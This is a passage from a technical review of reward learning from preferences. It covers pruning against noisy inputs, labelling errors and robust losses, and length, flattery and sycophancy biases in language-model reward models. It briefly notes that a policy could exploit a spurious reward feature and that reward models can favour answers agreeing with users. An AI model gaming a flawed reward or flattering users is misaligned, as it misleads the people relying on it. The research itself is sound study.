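An alternative is to learn during training which inputs the network should use. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, R2N (Robust-to-Noise), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*. They test it in simulated control tasks with extra inputs that are random numbers, freshly drawn from a bell curve. In Cheetah-run, in which a two-legged body must run, the state grows from 17 numbers to 171, 90 per cent of which are noise.

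R2N starts by randomly deleting 80 per cent of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward network. After every 100 training updates, it removes the 20 per cent of the remaining connections with the smallest weights. It then adds the same number of new connections where the gradient of the loss is largest, meaning where a new weight would reduce the loss fastest. In Cheetah-run, which has 171 state inputs and 128 first-layer units, about 4,400 of the 21,888 possible connections are active at any time, and each revision replaces about 880 of them. R2N applies the same procedure to the reinforcement learning agent's networks, which also receive the noise.

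The main baseline is PEBBLE, which lets the agent explore without reward before it learns from comparisons. A program labelled the pairs without errors, and each agent trained for a million steps. The table shows the average true reward per episode at the end of training, over 14 runs.

| Task | Labels | Share of noise in the state | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 400 | 90% | 660 | 717 |
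| Walker-walk | 4,000 | 90% | 341 | 455 |
| Cheetah-run | 1,000 | 90% | 238 | 405 |
| Quadruped-walk | 4,000 | 70% | 185 | 309 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 70% | 6 | 128 |

Adding R2N to SURF and RUNE, two extensions of PEBBLE, also produced significant gains in all five tasks. In Cheetah-run, R2N scored lower than plain PEBBLE without noise (710 against 765) but higher at 95 per cent noise (280 against 109).

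Muslimani and colleagues ran further tests in Cheetah-run with 90 per cent noise and 1,000 labels. These show that much of the gain comes from the agent's networks. The averages below are from five runs, so the R2N score differs slightly from the one above.

| Networks with pruned inputs | Final true reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 238 | 24 |
| Reward model only | 265 | 23 |
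| Agent only | 327 | 18 |
| Both (R2N) | 385 | 13 |
| Both, with a fixed random selection of connections | 377 | 14 |

Pruning the reward model alone raised the score by 27 points, which could be due to chance. When the agent's inputs were also pruned, pruning the reward model added 58 points. A fixed random selection of connections learned more slowly than R2N but did almost as well by the end. Such a selection cannot favour relevant inputs, so most of the final improvement in this task did not require the network to find them. R2N did find them to some extent, since relevant inputs ended up with more connections than noise inputs. The choice of connections mattered more in Humanoid-stand, where R2N scored 155 in five runs and the fixed selection scored 81.

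Two of the other baselines act only on the reward model. One penalises the absolute size of weights, and the other switches off random weights during training. In Cheetah-run they scored 240 and 219, about the same as PEBBLE. It is fairer to compare them with R2N applied to the reward model alone, which scored 265, so these results provide little evidence that R2N's way of pruning a reward model is better.

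Results with more labels support the same conclusion. Between 100 and 10,000 labels, PEBBLE's score in Cheetah-run rose only from 176 to 277 and R2N's from 373 to 416, both still far below their scores with 1,000 labels and no noise. If the reward model's main problem were noise inputs that fit the labels by chance, the gains should have been much larger, because chance correlations shrink about tenfold between 100 and 10,000 independent pairs. Scores probably stayed low because the noise also makes it hard to learn a policy, whatever the reward. In three of the five tasks, R2N performed comparably to agents that trained on the true reward in the same noisy environments.

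In a harder test, the team drew each noise input from the range of values that a real input takes. With 4,000 labels in Cheetah-run, R2N's score fell from 434 to 220 and PEBBLE's from 263 to 94. In Walker-walk, R2N no longer had an advantage over PEBBLE with either 4,000 or 10,000 labels.

These inputs were unrelated to the agent's behaviour, whereas the angular velocity in Reacher and the force readings in Feeding vary with behaviour and therefore with the labels. R2N may not remove such distractors, because it adds connections where the gradient is largest, and a distractor that accompanies the preferred behaviour can have a large gradient. In the earlier example, where the boxes always differ by 1 unit of size and 3 units of colour, the gradient for colour is three times the gradient for size, so R2N would tend to connect colour first.

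Muslimani and colleagues list tests with human raters, camera images and real robots as future work, along with tasks in which an input is relevant only some of the time. No other group appears to have published a test of the method.

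## Wrong labels and the features that explain them

In most of the robot and pruning experiments, a program compared the trajectories and made no errors. People make errors, and the effect on a reward model depends on whether they are random or linked to a feature. Suppose half the training pairs compare a large red box with a small blue one, and half compare a large blue box with a small red one. The true reward gives size a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 0. The table shows the weights that Bradley-Terry training approaches as the number of labels grows.

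| Errors added to the rater's choices | Large box chosen when red | Large box chosen when blue | Learned size weight | Learned colour weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10% of all labels flipped | 80% | 80% | 1.42 | 0 |
| 20% flipped, only when the large box is blue | 88% | 73% | 1.49 | 0.51 |

Random errors weaken the evidence for size without providing any for colour. The errors in the last row are just as frequent overall, but they make colour a real predictor of the labels. More labels from the same rater or a test on held-out labels would confirm the colour weight. The model still orders both kinds of pair correctly, but given two boxes of equal size, it predicts that the rater will choose the red one 62 per cent of the time. A policy could therefore earn learned reward by favouring red boxes.

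### One wrong label in ten

Random errors also make chance matches more common when labels are few. With ten correct labels, about two of a thousand unrelated features match all of them in one direction or the other. If one label is wrong, the true feature fits only nine, and the probability that an unrelated feature fits at least nine is

$$2 \cdot \frac{\binom{10}{10} + \binom{10}{9}}{2^{10}} = \frac{22}{1024} \approx 0.021$$

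About 21 of the thousand features therefore fit the labels at least as well as the true one. About two of them fit all ten labels, including the wrong one, so they fit better than the true feature. If every label were correct, a feature that fit by chance could at best tie with the true one.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Labels the true feature fits | Unrelated features (of 1,000) expected to fit as many |
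|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 0.008 |

More labels still remove the chance matches, although with 20 labels the expected number is about 200 times what it would be without errors.

A model with many inputs can also keep most of the weight on the true feature and use an irrelevant one to explain the wrong label. The Bradley-Terry loss makes this more likely. If the model predicts a reward gap of 4, a label that matches the prediction adds 0.018 to the loss and one that contradicts it adds 4.02, over 200 times as much. The model can reduce the larger loss by putting weight on any input that happens to be unusual in the mislabelled pair.

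### Four imperfect labellers

Tien and colleagues tested reward models on simulated labelling errors. Their labellers follow a version of the Bradley-Terry model that Lee, Smith and colleagues use in *B-Pref*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\left(r_t^A - r_t^B\right)\right)}$$

Here $r_t^A$ is the true reward of trajectory A at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the labeller chooses the better trajectory, and $\gamma$ reduces the influence of earlier steps. The team changed one thing at a time:

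- The stochastic labeller has $\beta = 1$, so it errs often on close pairs and rarely on easy ones.
- The myopic labeller has $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward earned 100 steps before the end counts for only 37 per cent of its value.
- The skipping labeller leaves out every pair in which both trajectories score below a threshold.
- The mistaken labeller flips 10 per cent of its labels at random.

Policies were much worse with the imperfect labellers than with an error-free labeller (infinite $\beta$), although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With the stochastic and skipping labellers, test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than models trained on fewer labels that reached 0.985.

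In one setting, the stochastic labeller got about 195 of 7,140 labels wrong (2.7 per cent) in one dataset and about 1,500 of 52,326 (2.9 per cent) in a larger one. The larger dataset appeared to make the policies worse. This is surprising because the labeller errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so unlimited labels on well-chosen pairs should reveal the true reward. One possible explanation is that its errors fall on pairs with similar rewards. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment, the planner seemed to depend on the order of such pairs, even though that order had little effect on accuracy.

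The skipping labeller's problem is probably missing comparisons rather than wrong labels. It never compares two bad trajectories, so the reward model gets little evidence about which bad behaviour is closer to success. A policy needs that information when it is just starting to learn.

The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true reward is zero when the two are equivalent. In the Feeding task, the reward learned from stochastic labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free labels on the training states (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). These distances are averages over three seeds. The differences are small, corresponding to correlations with the true reward of 0.96 against 0.95 on the training states and 0.95 against 0.97 on the policy states. The choice of policy states may affect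 the distance more than the labelling errors do. In the experiment with hidden food, the complete model had the same distance of 0.165 on the training states but 0.309 on the policy states.

Labelling errors usually increased the KL divergence between the training data and the trained policy's behaviour, but not in every case.

| Setting | Error-free labels | Stochastic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 7,140 labels | 6.8 | 8.9 |
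| Reacher, 52,326 labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Feeding, with distractors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | 7.0 | 8.0 |

In Feeding, label errors raised the divergence by 8.5 when the reward model had distractor inputs and by only 1.1 when it did not. Errors and distractors together also caused a large loss in policy performance. We would expect these results if the model used distractors to fit wrong labels. But the team did not publish saliency maps for these models, so there is no direct evidence that any particular distractor gained weight.

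### Errors that depend on the trajectories

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study errors that are more likely on some pairs than on others. Their labeller starts from the correct label and flips it with a probability $N(A, B)$ that depends on the two trajectories. Random errors are the special case where $N$ is constant. They define several other types:

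- Similarity noise makes errors more likely when two trajectories are alike. The team measures this either by the distance between the raw trajectories or by the distance between compressed versions from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to summarise its input in fewer numbers.
- Magnitude noise depends on how much the trajectories differ in a chosen feature, such as the average torque. A robot that applies large torques can look unstable and mislead a rater.
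- Margin noise flips the labels of the pairs to which the current reward model assigns the smallest reward gaps, so the affected pairs change as the model learns.
- Hybrid noise selects pairs by a weighted sum of the margin score and a similarity or magnitude score.
- Adversarial noise flips a label when the reward model already leans towards the wrong answer. This requires knowing the correct label, so it is a stress test and not a model of a rater.

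The printed formula for magnitude noise gives a flip probability of 2/3 if the first trajectory's average torque is 1 unit higher, and 1/3 if the two trajectories are swapped. This contradicts the paper's assumption that the order of the trajectories doesn't matter.

The team tested three simulated bodies that walk or run (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and three robot-arm tasks (Hammer, Sweep Into and Button Press), with 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of labels wrong. The main learner was RIME, a 2024 method designed to handle wrong labels. It keeps labels that agree with the reward model's predictions and flips those that disagree strongly. The table shows the average true return over five runs with 30 per cent of labels wrong.

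| Task | Random | Similarity (raw distance) | Magnitude | Margin | Hybrid (distance and margin) | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 625 | 498 | 369 | 550 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 381 | 440 | 182 | 295 | 408 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 216 | 195 | 156 | 85 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 197 | 3,897 | 1,618 | 385 | 87 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 851 | 1,477 | 860 | 821 | 814 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 1,306 | 3,477 | 865 | 1,124 | 714 |

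Across all error rates, patterned errors led to lower returns than random ones in 65 of 96 comparisons on the walking and running tasks and 49 of 60 on the arm tasks, counting from the paper's tables. Returns varied widely between runs, and all the comparisons for a given task and error rate share one random-error baseline, so an unusually high or low baseline affects several comparisons at once. On the walking and running tasks, a hybrid error type gave the lowest return in 10 of 12 combinations of task and error rate. But the team tried several mixing weights for the magnitude hybrid and chose one separately for each combination, which may exaggerate its effect.

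Patterned errors were sometimes less harmful than random ones. Similar trajectories tend to have similar rewards, so mislabelling them may do little harm. Li and colleagues also suggest that RIME can learn to recognise errors concentrated on pairs with large torques, which would explain the good results with magnitude noise in Walker.

### Denoising against no denoising

Li and colleagues also trained PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no mechanism for handling wrong labels. In HalfCheetah, with 40 per cent of labels wrong, RIME did best when the errors were random and failed completely with two types of patterned error.

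| Errors | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Hybrid (distance and margin) | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

The paper reports that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94 per cent of cases in HalfCheetah, 63 per cent in Walker and 56 per cent in Quadruped. If all four were equally good, each would miss first place in 75 per cent of cases, so only the HalfCheetah figure is evidence against RIME. The paper, however, concludes that methods without denoising can outperform RIME in most settings.

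A direct comparison with PEBBLE is more favourable to denoising. Across the six tasks, excluding adversarial noise, RIME had the higher average return in 93 of 132 cases with patterned errors (70 per cent) and 20 of 24 with random errors (83 per cent). Denoising therefore usually helped with patterned errors too, but less reliably than with random ones. In HalfCheetah, PEBBLE had the higher average return in 18 of 28 cases with patterned errors. RIME was the only denoising method in the study, so other filters may perform differently.

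The team also used vision-language models, which process both images and text, to label pairs. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the smallest of three models got 46 per cent of the labels wrong, mostly on pairs of similar images. The policy still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. A larger model got 7 per cent wrong, and the policy did worse than with random errors (−158 against −22), but the larger models had only one run each. In a task where a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, one model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal.

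Li and colleagues measured returns and did not examine what the reward models had learned. Their experiments show that the pattern of errors matters, but not that the models relied on distractors.

### Why a filter misses patterned errors

A random wrong label contradicts the other labels on similar pairs. The reward model learns from the majority and gives the wrong label a low probability, so that label has a high loss. RIME and similar filters use this loss to detect errors. If a feature makes errors common on one kind of pair, the model learns to predict those wrong labels, and their loss falls.

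In the box example with 20 per cent errors on large blue boxes, the model predicts that the rater will choose a small red box over a large blue one 27 per cent of the time, and each such choice has a loss of 1.30. When the large box is red, the rater sometimes chooses the small blue one because of Bradley-Terry randomness, and that choice has a loss of 2.13. A filter that removes the labels with the highest loss would therefore start with labels from the pairs that have no added errors. Removing those labels would make the preference for large red boxes look stronger and raise the colour weight further.

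If the rater erred on 80 per cent of the pairs with a large blue box, the model would learn the wrong order for them. A correct label would then have a loss of 1.30 and a wrong one only 0.32, so the filter would discard or flip the correct labels. Margin noise is also difficult to filter, because it affects pairs that the model scores nearly equally. Either label then has a loss of about 0.69, so the filter has no basis for choosing between them.

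Knowing which pairs are likely to be mislabelled would help. In Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues dropped the most similar pairs in proportion to the known error rate, which consistently worked better than ordinary RIME. When they treated the rate as unknown, they kept only the least similar half of the pairs, which helped at error rates of 30 and 40 per cent. Both versions require knowing in advance what the errors depend on.

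### Losses that tolerate random errors

Another approach changes the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. If the error rate $\epsilon$ is known and the same for every pair, a correction can remove its average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model:

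$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

At an error rate of 10 per cent, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss for the given label minus 0.125 times the loss for the reversed label. At 50 per cent, the labels carry no information and the correction is undefined, because its denominator, one minus twice the error rate, is zero.

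The same correction lets the reward model in the box example recover the true weights exactly if 10 per cent of all labels are randomly wrong. When the errors occur only on pairs with a large blue box, the correction makes the result worse because it is also applied to pairs that had no added errors. The size weight becomes 2.50, and the colour weight becomes 1.20, more than twice its value without the correction.

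The correction also needs an estimate of the error rate, and published figures vary. The *Guide* puts the rate at 5 to 20 per cent for most real data, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 per cent for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the need for a known rate. Let $z$ be the predicted reward gap in favour of the labelled choice. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every $z$. If $z$ is measured in the direction of the correct label, the expected loss with random errors is

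$$(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\epsilon)\,\ell(z) + \epsilon K$$

With some losses, such as the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^z)$, random label errors only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best reward function stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, whereas the usual loss keeps growing as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong.

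In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit has the higher reward, researchers flipped 40 per cent of the labels at random. Models trained with the usual loss then ordered 58 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 69 per cent for those trained with the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss also improved the results of language model training, with and without added errors, which were again random.

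Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising a symmetric loss gives a reward function that ranks options in the right order, and that optimising this reward function improves on the original policy. The proof assumes that every pair of options has some chance of appearing in the data and that the error rate doesn't depend on what is being compared, though it may depend on which position the better option occupies. They give the example of a rater who always favours one chatbot's answers regardless of quality. A model that recognises the chatbot's style could then predict every label, and no choice of loss would reveal the mistake. The theorem excludes this case by requiring error rates below one half.

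Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee does not ensure that the model learns the causal feature. If colour and size always vary together, the size model and the colour model have the same loss on correct labels, and so the same symmetric loss on noisy ones. Full coverage would rule this out, but a reward function can rank options correctly and still use a distractor to break ties. With the sigmoid loss, weights of 20 for size and 0 for colour do almost exactly as well on the four boxes as weights of 20 and 10. Adding comparisons between boxes of equal size would not help, because a rater who chooses evenly between them produces an average loss of 0.5 whatever gap the model predicts. With the usual Bradley-Terry loss, the even split would push the colour weight towards zero. The sigmoid loss tolerates errors partly because it discards information about how large the reward gaps are.

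### Estimating a separate error rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the error rate vary between pairs. If $p$ is the probability that the labelled choice is the preferred one, their model gives the observed label the probability

$$(1-\epsilon_x)\,p + \epsilon_x\,(1-p)$$

A logistic regression estimates the error rate $\epsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the model's estimates of their rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. A pair with an estimated error rate of 50 per cent has no influence, and above 50 per cent the method can treat the label as reversed.

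This model can describe a rater who makes more mistakes on long answers, but the same choices can sometimes be explained without mistakes, as the boxes illustrate. The rater chooses the large box 88 per cent of the time when it is red and 73 per cent when it is blue. Weights of 1.49 for size and 0.51 for colour explain these choices without errors, and so do weights of 2 for size and 0 for colour with a 20 per cent error rate on large blue boxes. The probability of each label is the same under both explanations. Which one the method finds depends on the features it allows in each part of the model and on how training proceeds.

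Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in *CleanRM* that error rates that vary from case to case usually can't be determined from noisy feedback alone. Their method therefore adds a small set of carefully checked labels. It estimates each case's error rate by making the corrected noisy labels resemble the checked ones on similar texts, then uses those rates to correct the loss. If the estimated rates are right, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. They developed the method for yes-or-no ratings of single answers, not for comparisons.

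In the box example, checking about 60 labels on pairs with a large blue box would usually be enough to tell a true rate of 88 per cent from one of 73 per cent. Checking labels on pairs with a large red box would not help, because both explanations predict 88 per cent there. The checkers must also not share the original rater's tendency to err on blue boxes.

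## The same failure in reward models for language models

People who rate chatbot answers can be too generous to long or flattering ones, much like the rater who errs on blue boxes. A reward model's reliance on such properties is harder to find and remove in text than in the robot tasks, for three reasons.

In Reacher, the experimenters could delete the distractors from a short list of measurements. A reward model for a chatbot instead receives the text of a prompt and a response. A language model converts this text into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a score. No single number in the embedding stands for length or politeness, so a developer can't remove either property by deleting one number.

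The comparisons also overlap very little. Each robot trajectory appeared in many pairs, but a chatbot prompt usually has one pair of responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often at most one person scores that pair. The data therefore rarely show how someone else would have judged it, or how the same person would have judged a shorter version of the same answer.

Finally, the properties often occur together. Complete answers, for example, are often long and contain lists. The language model that wrote the answers determined these combinations, and nobody chose them to make the properties vary independently.

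### Length, and whether people like it

Length was the first of these properties to attract much study. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) credits Singhal and colleagues (2024) with showing that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn length as a proxy for quality. It also cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

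Longer answers after training don't prove that a reward model is confused. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes answers also growing longer in systems that score them against a written checklist instead of a learned reward. In one of these systems, criteria that test whether something is present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and longer answers tended to meet more of those criteria.

Raters may also like length for its own sake, in which case it is a causal feature and a reward model that favours it has learned their preferences correctly. Part of the correlation between length and preference does seem to reflect what people want. In experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025), two methods made reward models less sensitive to length, but both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

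To tell causal confusion from a real preference, a study has to change one property of an answer, leave the rest alone, and compare the change in reward with an independent standard, such as people's judgement of the original and altered answers or whether each answer is correct.

### Altered answers judged by people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models against human judgement on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 queries for each property. All four had been trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. A language model rewrote an answer to each query so that it had more of the property. Because rewriting also changes a text in other ways, the language model then rewrote the altered answer to undo the change, and the team compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair,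 and the majority decided.

For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Some of this disagreement may come from pairs that people found equally good, because participants could declare a tie and the measure treats people as having rejected the altered answer unless a majority chose it.

For list formatting, by contrast, the reward models' preferences were close to people's. The models chose the version with a list in about 90 per cent of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 13 per cent of pairs.

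The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. But the models disagreed with people on 41 per cent of individual pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected of a model that ignored content. The reward models had thus learned roughly how often people prefer flattery, but little about the cases in which they prefer it. Three commercial chatbots that the team used as judges chose the flattering version in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs.

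Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. Annotators had preferred the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer used a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one used jargon. On the altered pairs, the average correlation between having more of a property and being preferred was 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data. This is plausible, but the imbalances also reflect whatever else differed between the answers.

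To correct this, the team fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had more of the unwanted property. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, mostly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The models had not overvalued lists or flattery compared with people, so training on pairs that always treated them as faults overcorrected the models.

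### Questions with a right answer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) judged five reward models by correctness, including the model that led a public ranking at the time. For each school mathematics problem, they collected an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding.

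All five models failed this test, in different directions. The oldest couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length but often chose the correct one once it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can create the opposite bias. Accuracy also fell, by an average of 22.6 per cent, when a correct answer began with a statement of uncertainty.

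The team tested whether the reward model favoured agreement with the user by adding the user's suggested answer to each question. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly without a suggestion. The table shows how often the model then favoured the user's answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (oldest) | 63% | 60% |
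| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A perfect model would have 0 per cent in the middle column and 100 per cent in the last. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows the clearest bias towards the user, since it nearly always accepts a right suggestion and accepts a wrong one more than half the time. DeBERTa's result is harder to interpret because it switched away from the right answer 40 per cent of the time even when the suggestion was correct. Some of its errors may therefore come from the changed wording of the question rather than a tendency to agree.

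Fein and colleagues could remove some biases from a finished reward model. For length, they averaged the embeddings of padded correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ in the space of embeddings. They then removed the part of each embedding $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

On a general test set, this reduced the oldest model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because making the models less likely to accept wrong suggestions also made them less likely to accept right ones or caused other problems. In the embeddings, agreement overlaps with information that the models need to judge answers.

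### When the labels favour flattery

Sometimes a reward model learns a bad preference because the labels contain it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a language model to compare answers according to a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. It then fitted a reward model that scores answers as a weighted sum of named criteria. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution called for a negative one.

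If the judge favoured sycophantic answers, this reward model was accurate about the labels, and more labels from the same judge would not have helped. The weight could instead reflect a quality that accompanied sycophancy but was missing from the criteria, which would be causal confusion. Developers can't tell which explanation is right from the fitted weight alone, but they could by using altered pairs. Because the criterion has a name, they can correct its weight in either case. The paper suggests restricting the sign of each weight and reports that penalising sycophancy made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

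### Planting a cue in the training data

Tests with altered answers show that a property affects the reward, but not how the reward model came to depend on it. Experimenters have to change the training data to find that out. Two studies added an irrelevant cue to preferred answers and trained reward models on the altered data.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. If they added the prefix independently to each answer, it appears only in the preferred answer in 64 per cent of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4 per cent. A model that chose the answer with the prefix in those pairs, and guessed on the rest, would get 80 per cent of the training labels right, compared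 with the 71 per cent accuracy of an ordinary reward model on unaltered test pairs.

In the test set, the prefix appeared on 30 per cent of the preferred answers and 30 per cent of the rejected ones, so it no longer indicated quality. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 59 per cent. A rough calculation suggests that the model relied on the prefix when only one of the two answers had it, which was the case in 42 per cent of test pairs. A model that relied only on the prefix in those pairs would get half of them right. If it kept its usual accuracy of 71 per cent on the other pairs, its overall accuracy would be 62 per cent, slightly above the observed figure.

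*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, discussed earlier for its theory of raters with different biases, also reports a test with a planted cue. It turns shoe reviews into comparisons in which the preferred response correctly states whether the review is positive or negative. In the training data, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The test sets varied how often this association held, from always to never. At worst, an ordinary reward model chose correctly only 31 per cent of the time. Random guessing gives about 50 per cent, so the model must have learned a rule that favoured the wrong response once the association changed.

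These experiments demonstrate causal confusion because the researchers created the correlation and knew it was irrelevant. The researchers also called the prefix and a similar phrase, "Yes, you are right", sycophancy, but a fixed opening phrase is much simpler than a tendency to agree with users. By contrast, the tests on released reward models involve real biases, but nobody retrained the models on data without the suspected correlations, so the origin of those biases is only inferred.

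### Truthful answers that also follow instructions

Natural properties of text can be just as hard to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score. In each pair, they always labelled the answer with the higher reward as preferred, and they labelled ties at random. The reward model, a small network on top of embeddings from a fixed language model, received only the texts and labels.

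The researchers selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the score differences. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs where one answer was more truthful but the other followed instructions better. The second column comes from a formula in the paper that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation in training | Training pairs where the factors disagree | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, factors disagree |
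|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy was lower on the disagreeing pairs even when the training data had no correlation. One reason is that these pairs have smaller reward gaps. If one answer is a point better on both scores, the gap is 1, but if it is a point better at following instructions and a point less truthful, the gap is 0.5. The correlation lowered accuracy on the disagreeing pairs further, from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell by less than 2 points, so testing on those alone would barely have revealed the effect. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

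The experiment shows that a model can fail to learn how much each of two relevant qualities matters. It doesn't show a model relying on a distractor, because both qualities were causal. Every combination of them still occurred in the data, so more labels could in principle have solved the problem.

### Raters who write their own prompts

Their other experiment concerns the rater's objective. In the HH-RLHF dataset, people who judged helpfulness mostly wrote ordinary requests, while people who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. The data therefore don't show which answer to a harmful request a person would find more helpful. Other researchers had generated artificial labels for the missing combinations, which let them vary how often the type of prompt matched the objective, from 50 per cent, where the two are unrelated, to 100 per cent, as in the original pattern.

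Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three reward models, each trained on 30,000 pairs and told which objective the rater had:

- The Base model receives the objective as one more input alongside the text embedding.
- The Multihead model first computes a shared representation of the text, without the objective. It then has a separate output for each objective.
- The Adversarial model adds a network that learns to predict the objective from the shared representation. During training, a step called gradient reversal flips the sign of this network's gradient before it reaches the representation. Each update therefore makes the objective harder to predict and removes information about the type of prompt.

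The representation is trained to minimise $L_{\text{BT}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the added network's error in predicting the objective. The experiments use $\lambda = 1$. The table shows accuracy on new pairs.

| Match rate in training | Mismatched pairs: Base / Multihead / Adversarial | Matched pairs: Base / Multihead / Adversarial |
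|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 / 62.9 / 63.7 | 60.9 / 66.0 / 66.3 |
| 80% | 56.7 / 58.6 / 61.3 | 63.7 / 67.6 / 67.9 |
| 90% | 55.9 / 56.3 / 58.9 | 64.2 / 67.9 / 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 / 53.8 / 53.5 | 64.1 / 67.9 / 68.4 |

As the match rate rose, all three models became better on matched pairs and worse on mismatched ones. The Adversarial model was still 3 points ahead of the Base model at a match rate of 90 per cent, when about 3,000 training pairs were mismatched. With no mismatched pairs, it did slightly worse than the other two, and none of the models reached 55 per cent. The better architecture helped the model learn from a few informative pairs but could not make up for having none. It also required data on each rater's objective, which companies that collect ratings from ordinary users don't usually have.

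### Crome: answers altered in one attribute

Some methods create the missing combinations artificially. One is Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. It needs an existing set of comparisons and a capable language model, and has four steps.

1. The language model names the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
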